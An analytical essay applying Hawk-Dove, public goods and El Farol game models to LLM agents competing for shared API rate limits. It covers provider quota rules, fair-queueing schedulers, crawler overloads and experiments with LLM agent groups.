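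In the linear public goods game, local comparison halves the limit to V/K > Q/2, so contributors in the running example now win in communities of up to four. In a community of four, each contributor gives up 25 points to produce 60 and gets back only 15, a net loss of 10. Local comparison also allows cooperation in the stricter game, where contributors get no return from their own contribution, if V/K > Q − 1. In Snowdrift at V/K = 3, the largest community in which shovellers win grows from ten members to 231.

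In Hawk-Dove, increasing community size no longer always shifts the outcome in the same direction. Doves always win in pairs, whatever V/K is. In larger communities, they win only when V/K is below a limit, which is 2.11 for communities of three, 1.86 for four, 1.94 for five and 2.90 for ten. As communities grow from two to four, payoffs inside the community begin to matter, and at these sizes they favour hawks. From five upwards, hawks' growing losses from fighting each other outweigh this advantage. At V/K = 2.4, the formula implies that doves win in pairs, lose in communities of three to seven and win again from eight upwards. Advice to prefer large groups is therefore sound only for groups that are already fairly large, unless comparison is clearly global.

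### Forty agents in a few communities

The limits so far assume a very large number of communities. In public goods games, fewer communities always make cooperation harder, because a strategy has fewer opportunities to benefit from the comparison between communities and its success inside its first community matters more. In Hawk-Dove, Pires and Broom found no consistent trend.

Pires and Broom's weak-selection formula also covers small numbers of communities, so we can apply it to the forty agents of the grouping problem. The table gives the results we calculated from the formula under global comparison. Pires and Broom did not calculate these cases. V is the same for every community, whatever its size.

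| Forty agents in | Contributors win if V/K is above | Doves win if V/K is below | Hawks win if V/K is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs | 2.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 groups of 4 | 4.33 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 4 groups of 10 | 13 | 2.13 | 2.76 |
| 2 groups of 20 | 39 | 3.45 | 6.15 |

Hawk-Dove has two limits because selection can favour newcomers of both kinds. Between the limits, a lone dove among hawks and a lone hawk among doves each have a better than 1-in-40 chance of taking over, so neither strategy is secure. At V/K = 2.4, four communities of ten are in this range. Doves won when there were very many communities of ten, but under the formula a lone hawk is at a disadvantage only when there are at least 16. With two communities of twenty, doves win clearly. In the public goods game, contributors still win only in pairs.

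The other simplification is weak selection, but Pires also tested stronger selection with ten communities. In public goods games, larger communities still needed a higher V/K. In Hawk-Dove, stronger selection widened the range in which a lone dove had a better-than-neutral chance of taking over. The thesis shows these Hawk-Dove results for a case where doves always win in pairs, the pattern of local comparison.

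### A quota that grows with the group

All these results assume that V stays constant as Q changes. In the public goods game, a larger community can produce more in total, but in Hawk-Dove it divides the same pool among more agents. A dove's share falls from 15 points in a community of four to 3 points in a community of twenty. Part of the apparent effect of size is therefore due to scarcity, because the pool becomes smaller relative to the number of agents that might fight over it.

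Whether V is constant depends on what the developer can change. It is constant if each API key has a limit of 60 requests a minute and the developer chooses how many agents share a key. But if the developer divides a single quota among groups in proportion to their number of agents, larger groups get larger pools. Pires and Broom do not analyse this case, but their formula covers it. If each agent adds a fair share s to the pool, then V = sQ, and dividing the limit on V/K by Q gives the limit on s/K.

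| Community size Q | Constant pool: doves win if V/K is below | Growing pool: doves win if s/K is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 18.3 | 0.18 |

Large communities no longer have an advantage, and beyond about ten agents, greater size becomes a disadvantage, because V and the hawks' losses now grow together. A larger community still has more mixtures in which hawks lose, but a lone hawk in it also wins a larger prize. Doves can't win in a community of any size unless the loss from a fight is at least about four times an agent's fair share, and in a community of a hundred it must be more than five times.

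Suppose the forty agents share 600 points a minute, or 15 each. Ten groups of four would each have a pool of 60 points and a V/K of 2.4, while two groups of twenty would each have a pool of 300 and a V/K of 12. Hawks win in both cases. Under the limits for small numbers of communities, doves would win in the groups of four if the loser of a fight lost more than about 62 points, and in the groups of twenty only if the loser lost more than about 87. On this model, a developer who splits one quota proportionally has no reason to prefer large groups.

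This calculation keeps K constant. That seems reasonable if K is the work lost when one session fails, because that loss doesn't depend on how many other agents share the key. If fights over larger pools destroyed proportionally more work, V/K would stay the same and the original limits would apply.

### Groups that vary in size

In the main model, all communities are the same size and all their members always meet together. On a real key, the number of active agents changes from minute to minute. Broom and colleagues examined varying group sizes in a very large population that forms random groups. They set K to 1 and the average number of companions to five, and compared low, moderate and high variation in group size.

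In Hawk-Dove, more variation in group size raised the equilibrium share of doves when the prize, V, was low and reduced it when V was high. At V = 3, doves survived at all three levels of variability. At V = 4, they survived only when group sizes varied least, and at V = 5 they disappeared at all three levels.

Variation in group size produces more very small groups, which help both strategies. A hawk in a small group meets fewer rivals. A dove is more likely to meet no hawks, and it shares the pool with fewer others. Doves benefit more when V is low and hawks are rare, while hawks benefit more when V is high and most agents are hawks. Unpredictable numbers of active agents therefore make grabbing more likely when V is high, whereas in the linear public goods game they encourage contributing.

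Pires's thesis removes the communities altogether. Agents move at random among many places, so group sizes are random and members change constantly. A larger average number of agents per place still favours doves when the pool at each place is constant. The thesis's formulas imply that doves win if V/K is below about 0.67 with an average of three agents per place, and below about 2.9 with an average of twenty. But above these limits there is now a wide range in which each strategy can invade the other, so neither wins outright. With an average of twenty, this range extends to a V/K of about 9.6. In isolated communities, by contrast, the range vanishes as the number of communities grows.

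*The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation* (Haq, Schimit and Broom, 2024) uses the same payoffs for agents that coordinate their movements, for instance by following the majority to the most crowded place. In their model, hawks generally do worse than in the classic two-player game because more than two agents can meet at once. This supports the explanation based on fights among hawks, since the result doesn't depend on communities staying apart.

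### Operators who copy what works

These results apply to LLM agents only if something replaces one strategy with another. The most natural candidate is the operator, the person or company that runs an agent and chooses its model, instructions and retry settings. An operator who sees another agent get more done may copy its configuration, as the simulated users do in Willis and colleagues' study. A hawk might then be a configuration that sends many requests at once and immediately resends those that fail, and a dove one that keeps to an equal share.

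Different habits of copying correspond to different update rules. An operator who replaces the worst performers with whatever a colleague uses is making a global comparison. An operator who reviews agents in random order and gives each the best configuration on the same key is making a local comparison. In pairs with V/K = 2.4, the first habit spreads hawks and the second spreads doves. No one has measured which habit is more common, so this part of the prediction remains open.

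Weak selection may be fairly realistic here, because success in getting quota is only one of the reasons operators choose a configuration, along with others such as price, accuracy and familiarity. The assumption that agents mostly copy others in their own pool fits less well, because a set of instructions published online can reach every community at once. The limits for separate communities depend on isolation, which fast copying between communities removes.

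The model also changes one agent at a time, while a software update may change all of an operator's agents at once. A company that owns all forty agents loses from every fight among them, and it can instruct them all to share instead of waiting for selection. The evolutionary reading applies better to a key or server that several teams use, with each team judging only its own results.

A takeover can also be slow. Even without selection, a strategy that takes over a single mixed group of ten needs 90 replacement steps on average, and in a group of a hundred it needs 9,900. Under strong selection, it can take far longer. Pires cites a result that the time to fixation grows exponentially with population size in two-player games where each strategy does better when rare, as in Hawk-Dove with K above V. A large community may therefore contain both hawks and doves for as long as anyone observes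 it. Over such periods, the equilibrium within one group, with a few hawks among many doves, is a better guide to what an observer would find than the strategy that would eventually take over.

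## Deployed systems: how quota rules decide which game is played

Whether a quota creates a Hawk-Dove contest depends on what happens to requests over the limit. In the Hawk-Dove model, an agent that grabs leaves the doves with nothing, a grabber loses K if it loses a fight, and a dove never loses more than its share. Providers and server operators choose rules that may produce all, some or none of these effects, so agents using two keys with the same limit of 60 requests a minute can be playing different games.

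### Who gets through when the pool runs short

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, a store of allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. (These tokens are units of allowance, not pieces of text.) Each request draws on the store, and if too little is left, the API returns error 429 (too many requests). A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request per second, so agents that send requests in the same second can exceed it even if the rest of the minute is idle. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* contains the same warning. Google applies the limits of its Gemini API to each project, not each key, so giving every agent its own key doesn't give them separate quotas. If the limit is 20 requests a minute, the project's 21st request in a minute fails, whichever agent sends it.

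Under these rules, a request succeeds if it arrives while there is allowance left, no matter how much the agent has already used. An agent's share therefore depends on how often it asks. If *A* requests arrive in random order and *A* exceeds the limit of 60, an agent that sends *a* of them has 60*a*/*A* accepted on average. This is scramble competition, whereas in the basic Hawk-Dove game the winner of a fight takes the whole resource.

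Suppose four agents share the pool of 60. Three send 15 requests each, their fair share, and the fourth sends 60. Of the 105 requests, 60 succeed, so the fourth agent gets about 34 and each of the others gets fewer than nine. If all four send 60, each gets 15 again, and the API rejects 180 requests a minute. In a group of any size, an agent gets more by sending more, because its fraction of the requests rises. But as long as rejections carry no penalty, the group still gets its 60, and sending extra requests only changes how they are divided.

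Servers that queue requests instead of rejecting them have the same weakness if they work first come, first served. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested a server with two clients. One sent 90 requests a minute and the other 180, both more than the server could handle. Under first come, first served, the faster client always got more service.

Google Cloud has a different rule for a pool that many customers share. Each organisation has a threshold that depends on its spending over the past 30 days. An organisation may exceed its threshold while there is spare capacity, but when demand is high, Google throttles the excess first. A 429 error there means the customer is competing with others for capacity, not that it has used up a quota. This resembles the variant of Hawk-Dove in which doves expel hawks, except that the provider does the expelling,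 so no dove has to give up any of its payoff to do it.

The protection is incomplete, since Google warns that any traffic in the pool can get errors when demand is high. A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, describes sending 1,987 requests at low usage and having about 4.6% of them fail even after up to six attempts. This is one customer's experience, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

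### What a rejection costs

Sending more requests carries no penalty only if rejections carry none. The smallest penalty is having to wait, and OpenAI's example of a minimum delay is 56 seconds. If a rejection specifies no delay, OpenAI recommends exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failure and adds a small random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same time. Backing off is dove-like behavior, whereas resending immediately is an attempt to grab more of the quota.

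Operators can also create grabbers by accident. OpenAI's software libraries already retry failed requests, so if a library makes three attempts each time and the developer's code calls it six times, one request can become 18. Even moderate retrying can cause trouble if it isn't coordinated. Agyemang and colleagues point out that ten agents responding to the same error may all retry at the same time and exceed the limit again.

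A rejected request can also use up quota, as it does on OpenAI's API, and this leaves less for the whole organisation, not just for the agent that resent the request. Exaggerated requests have the same effect. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum output an agent allows for and the estimated length of its request, so an agent that allows for 8,000 tokens and writes 500 takes 8,000 from the shared limit. Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model actually produces, so allowing for too many takes nothing from the other agents.

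The greatest harm is lost work. In *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications*, Khan, Jain and colleagues (2024) analysed a day of traffic from 34 applications on Microsoft's Copilot platform. About 27% of requests set off more than one model call. A user who reaches the limit partway through such a task gets no answer, and the earlier calls are wasted, which in this data could mean more than 30,000 tokens.

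This loss is the closest match to K, but K falls only on grabbers. On a shared key, an agent that has kept to its fair share can also find the bucket empty halfway through a task and lose all its work. A loss that falls on sharers and grabbers alike doesn't deter grabbing, so Hawk-Dove fits only if grabbers are more likely to suffer it, for instance because the operator throttles the heaviest users first.

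### The request game

If an overload blocks everyone, the result is a different commons, the request game. Each of n agents asks for an amount, and agent i, which asks for x<sub>i</sub>, gets

$$x_i \text{ if } x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n \le V, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This game passes the test for a commons dilemma, because a newcomer's request can never help the agents already there. But equal sharing is stable in this game, which it never is in basic Hawk-Dove. If four agents each ask for 15 of the 60 units, one that switches to 16 causes an overload and gets nothing, and one that switches to 14 gets only 14. Any other division that adds up to exactly 60 is also stable, including 57, 1, 1 and 1. So an agent can still gain at the others' expense if it can commit to a large request before they decide.

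An outcome where every agent gets nothing can also be stable. If all four ask for 20, the total is 80 and nobody gets anything. No agent can gain by lowering its own request, because the other three already claim the whole pool. For this to happen in a group of four, everyone has to ask for a third more than the fair share, but in a group of forty, where the fair share is 1.5, asking for 1.54 is enough.

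Larger groups are also more vulnerable to mistakes. If each agent independently asks for too much in one minute out of fifty, four agents avoid an overload in 92% of minutes, but forty avoid it in only 45%. The request game is a commons in which cooperation gets harder as the group grows, so Hawk-Dove's tendency to favour sharing in large groups doesn't extend to every fixed pool.

Some API limits may count rejected requests as well as accepted ones. Suppose such a limit allows 60 requests in any 60 seconds. If agents together keep sending 80 a minute, the count never drops below the limit, and every new request fails until they slow down. OpenAI doesn't publish how it counts requests, but it warns that continuous resending can prolong the problem.

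A rapid increase in use can have a similar effect. Anthropic has a ramp limit, which caps how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow. Requests that exceed it can fail even when the organisation is below its normal limit, so one agent's burst can cause errors for the other agents.

Agyemang and colleagues' simulation produced the kind of sudden collapse that the request game predicts. On a simulated API with a limit of 50 requests a minute, all the agents finished in a run of five, but none finished in runs of ten, twenty or fifty. The collapse was partly a result of the design, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. When the researchers ran ten agents on two real local servers, which queue requests instead of rejecting them, all ten finished on both.

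### Caps and fair queues

The simplest remedy is a cap on each user. Anthropic lets customers divide an organisation into workspaces with their own limits. In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, leaving at least 10,000 for the others. The cap protects workspaces from each other, but agents inside one workspace still share its limit. Customers can also set caps that add up to more than the organisation's limit, so that workspaces compete for part of the quota.

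If the agents' caps add up to the whole pool, an agent gains nothing by asking for more than its cap, but no agent can use another's unused share. For example, if four agents share a pool of 60 requests with a cap of 15 each and only two are active, those two can use only 30 requests.

Fair queueing avoids this waste. In 2024, Sheng and colleagues adapted it to language models with their Virtual Token Counter. The server keeps a running count of the tokens it has processed for each client, with a higher weight for output tokens because they take more work. When there is room for another request, it takes one from the waiting client with the lowest count. Capacity that one client leaves unused goes to the others. When a client returns after a pause, the server raises its count, so an agent that holds back can't claim the missed service later.

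Sheng and colleagues compared the rules on ten minutes of adapted traffic from a public chatbot site, with 27 clients. They measured how much less service clients received than the best-served client, excluding differences due to a client asking for less.

| Rule | Average service gap | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 777 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 779 |
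| Cap of 5 requests a minute per client | 84 | 340 |
| Cap of 20 | 196 | 694 |
| Cap of 30 | 309 | 747 |

The strictest cap gave the most equal result but cut the server's output by more than half. Fair queueing narrowed the gap by about 40% without lowering output.

Later researchers object to the counter's definition of an equal share. *Equinox* (2025) argues that equal numbers of tokens can require very different amounts of computing. Khan and colleagues object that the counter gives a bot that floods the server as much service as a genuine user. Their alternative throttles only when the system is overloaded and sets limits based on what each application normally needs.

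An agent can also get more of the quota by starting subagents if the server treats each one as a separate client. If one of four agents starts three subagents, it accounts for four of seven clients and gets about 34 of the 60 units, the same as it would get under first come, first served by sending four times as many requests as each of the others. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, prevent this by giving each share to the agent that started the task, which then divides it with its subagents. Their system, Duru, gives priority to the tasks furthest behind their fair share. It reduced the delays of the worst-served agents by 44% on average while processing between 92% and 127% as much as existing systems.

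The next table gives the payoffs of four agents under each rule when V is 60. Grabbing means sending or asking for 60 instead of 15.

| Rule | All four share | One grabs | All four grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, free retries | 15 each | Grabber 34.3, others 8.6 each | 15 each |
| Hawk-Dove with K = 25 | 15 each | Grabber 60, others 0 | −3.75 each |
| Request game | 15 each | 0 for everyone | 0 for everyone |
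| Cap of 15, or a fair queue | 15 each | 15 each | 15 each |

Hawk-Dove is the only game here in which an agent gains by grabbing when the others share, but everyone loses when all of them grab. With free retries, an agent can still gain by grabbing, but there is no collective loss when everyone does it. In the request game, everyone still loses if all agents grab, but an agent gains nothing by grabbing when the others ask for their fair shares.

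### Where agents add to the pool

Agents under a quota sometimes produce something that others can use, such as a cache of text that the model has already processed and doesn't have to process again. On most of Anthropic's models, writing to the cache counts towards the input limit but reading from it doesn't. An organisation with a limit of two million tokens a minute can therefore process ten million if it reads 80% of its input from the cache.

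Suppose four agents need the same 10,000-token description of a project and can all read the same cache. The agent that stores it uses 10,000 tokens of quota and saves the others 30,000. The cached text is a public good because storing it creates capacity for the other agents. They may not face much of a dilemma, however, because the first agent needs the text anyway and gives up little by storing it, so K is close to zero. V/K then exceeds any realistic group size, and the public goods model predicts that agents will contribute. Agents are tempted to free-ride again if sharing requires effort, such as rewriting prompts so that they all begin with the same text.

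Paying for a larger quota is a public good with a threshold. For Google's Gemini Pro models, an organisation's token threshold rises from one million to two million a minute when it spends more than $2,000 in 30 days. If four teams spend $450 each, the total is $1,800. Any one of them could double the token threshold for all four by spending another $201, but each would prefer that another team did.

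Heavy use raises Anthropic's ramp limit, which equals the organisation's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step and falls after a quieter period. Agents that use little now therefore leave the organisation less room for a sudden increase later, whereas using less of a pool that regrows leaves more for later.

| Rule | Game | When selfish behaviour pays |
|---|---|---|
| The first to ask gets served, and retries are free | Scramble, or Hawk-Dove with K near zero | Always |
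| Grabbers that collide lose time or work | Hawk-Dove | While there are fewer than V/K hawks |
| An overload blocks everyone | Request game | Only if the others leave room |
| Each agent has a cap or a place in a fair queue | Almost no contest | If an agent can pass as several |
| The provider throttles heavy users first | Caps in a shortage, a scramble otherwise | While there is spare capacity |
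| Stored text saves quota for others | Public goods game | If storing it costs an agent more than it gets back |
| Joint spending raises the limit | Public goods game with a threshold | Unless an agent's own payment decides the outcome and is worth it |

A single system can combine several of these rules. Within the same minute, four agents on one API key may scramble for requests, lose work when they collide, and save each other tokens through a cache.

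### Contention on real systems

The best-documented overloads involve crawlers, programs that collect web pages, in this case as material for language models. Crawlers need not be LLM agents, but they compete for a fixed capacity. *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) describes their effect on SourceHut, a small code-hosting site that DeVault founded. He reports dozens of brief outages a week and says he spent between 20% and 100% of his working time each week on countermeasures. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator at kernel.org, which hosts Linux kernel development, confirmed that bots took up much of his time too.

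The crawlers' requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, none of which sent more than one request in any period that SourceHut measured. A cap per address is useless against such traffic, and a fair queue would give the crawlers tens of thousands of shares. DeVault (2025) reports in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut instead installed a filter called Anubis. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing problem before it can load a page, so every request takes computing work, whoever sends it. A few years earlier, SourceHut had responded to cryptocurrency miners by charging for the computing service they were exploiting.

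These measures did not end the contention. SourceHut (2026) reports that crawlers still cause outages and that projects written mostly by AI tend to use unusually large amounts of computing time for automated builds. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new projects written with generative AI, although it ranks politics and ethics above resource use among its reasons.

In an outage, crawlers and human visitors all get nothing, as in the request game. But a crawler whose request fails loses one page and can retry later, while the site's staff and users bear most of the harm. If K is that small for the crawlers, they have little reason to hold back in either Hawk-Dove or the request game.

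It is harder to establish what the crawlers' operators intended. DeVault calls the crawlers malicious because they disguised themselves as ordinary visitors and adapted when he blocked them, whereas Willis and colleagues cite the same kind of overload as an accident. The disguise suggests that someone wanted to avoid being blocked, but not that anyone wanted the site to fail. Intent is also unclear in the Copilot data, where 99 per cent of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute but the maximum was about 10,000. Khan and colleagues warn that a limit might mark many users as abusive when they merely have different needs.

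Agents can starve each other of service even when none of them tries to take more than its share. Lee and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on a server that kept each agent's processed text in memory while the agent ran a tool. This avoids repeated work, but it also fills the memory with text for agents that aren't using the model. The researchers measured slowdown as the service an agent would have received under equal sharing divided by the service it got, so 1 is fair. As more agents ran at once, the 99th-percentile slowdown rose from 2.7 to 22.9. The server's memory policy, which the agents hadn't chosen, left the worst-served 1% with less than a twentieth of a fair share.

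The size of K is just as hard to judge from such cases, because it matters only relative to V. The three agents that failed in Agyemang and colleagues' real incident each lost about 45,000 tokens. Their program assumes by default that an Anthropic key allows 80,000 tokens a minute, which would make V/K about 1.8. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows two million for Claude Opus 5.5, which would make V/K about 44 for the same loss. In a group of forty agents, Hawk-Dove predicts two hawks at the first ratio and forty at the second.

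Neither number measures the real ratio. A lost token may be worth more or less to an agent than an unused one, and with two million tokens a minute, forty agents may all have enough. Calculating V/K requires knowing what one more minute of quota is worth to the agent that gets it, and none of these reports includes that.

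## Experiments in which AI agents request a fixed capacity

An experimenter who designs a game also sets its payoffs, so nobody has to estimate what a minute of quota is worth. The games closest to a shared quota descend from one that the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994, about a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the original version, in which N people decide separately each week whether to go. The bar is enjoyable only if attendance stays below a limit, and people can predict attendance only from past weeks. A prediction that everyone shares tends to be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet evening, they will all go and fill the bar.

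### The El Farol game and Hawk-Dove

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had N LLM agents share a resource with a capacity of C units. In each round, each agent either requests one unit or waits. If there are at most C requests, each agent that requested scores +1 and each agent that waited scores −1. If there are more than C, the system is overloaded and the scores are reversed. The minority game is the case where N is odd and C is (N − 1)/2, so whichever option fewer agents choose wins.

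The table compares this game with Hawk-Dove for a group of four. The El Farol capacity is two units, and the Hawk-Dove pool is worth V = 60 with K = 25.

| Requesters or hawks | Each requester | Each waiter | Each hawk expects | Each dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 | – | 15 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | – | −3.75 | – |

When every agent holds back, doves share the pool, but in El Farol the capacity goes unused and everyone loses a point. El Farol requesters do each other no harm until they exceed the capacity, whereas a second hawk is enough to start a fight. In an overload no requester gains anything, while one hawk always wins the pool. The games differ most in how they reward restraint when others are greedy. A dove facing hawks gets nothing, but an El Farol agent that waits out an overload gets the best score available.

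The two games do make similar predictions about how many agents request or play hawk. If fewer than C agents request, a waiting agent would gain by requesting. If more than C + 1 request, a requester would gain by waiting, because the system would still be overloaded without it. In equilibrium the number of requesters is therefore C or C + 1, however large the group, just as the number of hawks lies between V/K and V/K + 1.

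If identical agents choose at random instead, each requests at the rate that makes requesting and waiting equally likely to win. For C = 2, that rate is about 65% in a group of four, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds, and 5.5% in a group of forty, which overloads it in 38%. El Farol thus predicts, as Hawk-Dove does, that agents hold back more often as the group grows. But it isn't a commons dilemma, because the group doesn't benefit when everyone holds back. Each agent scores −1 if all wait, the same as if all request.

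### Overload in groups of three and four

Mori and Johnson report 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents (N) and a capacity (C) of one or two. They analysed 154 agent instances, where an instance is one agent in one run. The agents knew N, C and recent attendance, and their instructions were to maximise their own total payoff. They did not know that the other players were language models.

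For comparison, Mori and Johnson used agents that request at random with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, each requests with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the chance of overload. With four agents and two units, the chance of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

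In groups of four with two units, smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds. Larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents coordinate worse than random choice and that more capable models make matters worse.

The first conclusion depends on the baseline. Requesting at rate C/N keeps demand near capacity, but the agents had instructions to maximise their own scores, and selfish random play in this configuration causes overload 57% of the time. The smaller models caused overload slightly less often than that. Mori and Johnson point out a similar gap for three agents and one unit of capacity. The random strategy with the highest payoff in that case is to request half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds.

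The larger models did badly even by the selfish standard. Four agents acting independently would each have to request about 74% of the time to cause overload in 72.5% of rounds. At that rate, an agent would win more often by waiting.

However, the instructions had a larger effect than model size. Most agents received a sentence describing a personality. Mori and Johnson tested four of these personalities with a capacity of one, in groups of three large-model agents that all had the same personality. Cautious agents, told to prefer staying home when in doubt, produced overload in 25% of rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from the random baseline. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents told that patterns repeat, and 89% for optimists told to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded. These rates span 64 percentage points, compared with a difference of 19 between larger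 and smaller models.

### Whether the agents split into hawks and doves

Mori and Johnson also sorted the 154 agents into three clusters by their behaviour. For each cluster, "longest drought" is the average of the most consecutive rounds each agent went without getting a unit.

| Cluster | Share of agents | Rounds in which they requested | Longest drought | Rounds in which they requested during an overload |
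|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35.0 rounds | 73.7% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds | 20.6% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds | 18.3% |

Despite the names, the Opportunistic agents are the most hawkish. The Conservative ones look like doves shut out by hawks, and three of them never got a unit in 100 rounds. But a hawk-dove split occurs within one group, and these clusters pool agents from groups with different sizes, capacities and instructions. Personality predicts the cluster fairly well, with 58% of the cautious agents in the Conservative cluster and 73% of the optimists in the Opportunistic one. The experimenters may therefore have largely assigned the roles themselves.

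The method of adding randomness may also have shaped the clusters. In some runs, a program reversed 15% of the agents' decisions at random. An agent that always decided to request would then request in 85% of rounds, and one that always decided to wait would request in 15%. These rates are close to the averages of the Opportunistic and Conservative clusters, so many agents may have made the same choice every time.

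In this game, an agent that waits through a drought of a hundred overloaded rounds gets no capacity but scores a point each round. It would have scored zero in Hawk-Dove. Conservative agents may therefore have been following a profitable strategy rather than giving way to stronger rivals.

Two of Mori and Johnson's figures are also hard to reconcile. They classify 19 of the 20 large-model agents in one set of four-agent runs as Aggressive. With a capacity of two, an overload requires at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have requested during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The Aggressive cluster's average would then exceed the reported 20.6% even if its other 23 members had never requested during an overload. Either the 72.5% and 20.6% figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

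Mori and Johnson acknowledge that group size, capacity, model size, personality and the source of randomness varied together, and they give no confidence intervals for the comparison of model sizes. The models are also old. The experiment is good evidence that one sentence of instructions can determine whether a small group overloads its resource, but weak evidence that the models' capability does.

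Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, studied a larger group, which came closer to its limit. They placed 20 agents in a simulated space around a bar with a 60% limit. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, the agents could talk to each other, formed social groups and kept attendance slightly above the limit. Takata and colleagues found that the agents balanced the numerical limit against the social appeal of the bar, much as people do. Agents sharing an API quota would not have this social reason to use it.

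### Capacity relative to the number of agents

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used the same payoffs to study scarcity. Seven agents ran six small models with 124 million to 410 million parameters (one model appeared twice), and the capacity ranged from one to six. Each model read a string of digits showing how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next digit, but it did not choose actions. A separate program used the model's predictions to calculate the probability that demand would stay within capacity. "Followers" made requests with roughly that probability, and "anti-followers" did the reverse.

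Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Agents that flip a coin weighted to request with probability C/N.
2. Identical models that adjust how far they follow the forecast, depending on their results.
3. Different models without this learning.
4. Different models with learning.
5. Different models with learning that also form groups with similar agents.

The ranking reversed when the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) was about 0.5. Below that, the weighted coins caused the least overload and the identical learners the most. Above about 0.6, the two most sophisticated levels had almost no overload. Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents. With 15 agents, group formation reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

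Johnson attributes this to the size of the blocs that act together. At the most sophisticated level, the seven agents usually formed two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. A bloc of three fits within a capacity of four but overloads a capacity of two. Without the grouping mechanism, larger blocs can form, which is worse when capacity is scarce. When capacity is plentiful, the fixed blocs make demand vary more than necessary.

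Johnson advises that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations run "identical cheap firmware". The experiment supports this only if the firmware decides at random, with odds set for that capacity and number of cars. Identical models that learned from experience performed worst.

With a capacity of one, the most sophisticated agents overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, yet the followers among them won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting from collective failure. But a request can win only in the 8.5% of rounds without overload, so the followers must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by waiting. They held back when their model predicted heavy demand. In El Farol, holding back wins when the system overloads, but under Hawk-Dove payoffs it would have earned them nothing in those rounds.

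The models had no goal and no information that a resource existed, so they are not LLM agents in the usual sense. Johnson's code also created the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them on their own. The experiment still shows how agents with similar forecasts can overload a resource without any of them trying to take more than its share.

### Newer models and the problem of acting alike

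In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested the effect of capability with fewer confounds. Groups of 11 agents played the minority game, which is El Farol with a capacity of five. Some ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All had the same neutral instructions, with no assigned personalities, and saw the winning sides of the last three rounds.

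A lone Pro agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the Flash-Lite agents, a difference smaller than its standard error of 0.13. With two or three Pro agents, the difference was close to zero. With six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points a round less than the Flash-Lite agents. When all 11 agents used the same model, Pro lost 0.40 points per agent per round and Flash-Lite lost 0.26. Agents choosing by coin flip would lose about 0.25, so Flash-Lite, the weaker model, did about as well as chance, and Pro did worse.

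Chong and colleagues had calculated the expected scores for two extreme cases. If the six Pro agents herded, all following one rule without allowing for each other, they would score 0.30 less than the rest. If they divided themselves between the two sides as well as possible, they would score 0.36 more. The result was clearly closer to herding, and the choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of about 0.25.

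The researchers then gave every agent a private random number, which it could use like a coin flip to make its choice. This reduced the correlation in two of the three mixed groups where they could measure it, but it did not give the Pro agents an advantage. Few agents seem to have used the number this way. The obvious rule is to pick one option when the number is below one half and the other when it is above, and only 58% of Pro's choices matched it, compared with 50% expected by chance. This was a pilot with one pair of models and one to three runs per condition. The results support Mori and Johnson's suspicion that stronger models can coordinate worse, but the researchers attribute the problem to too many copies of one model rather than to strength itself.

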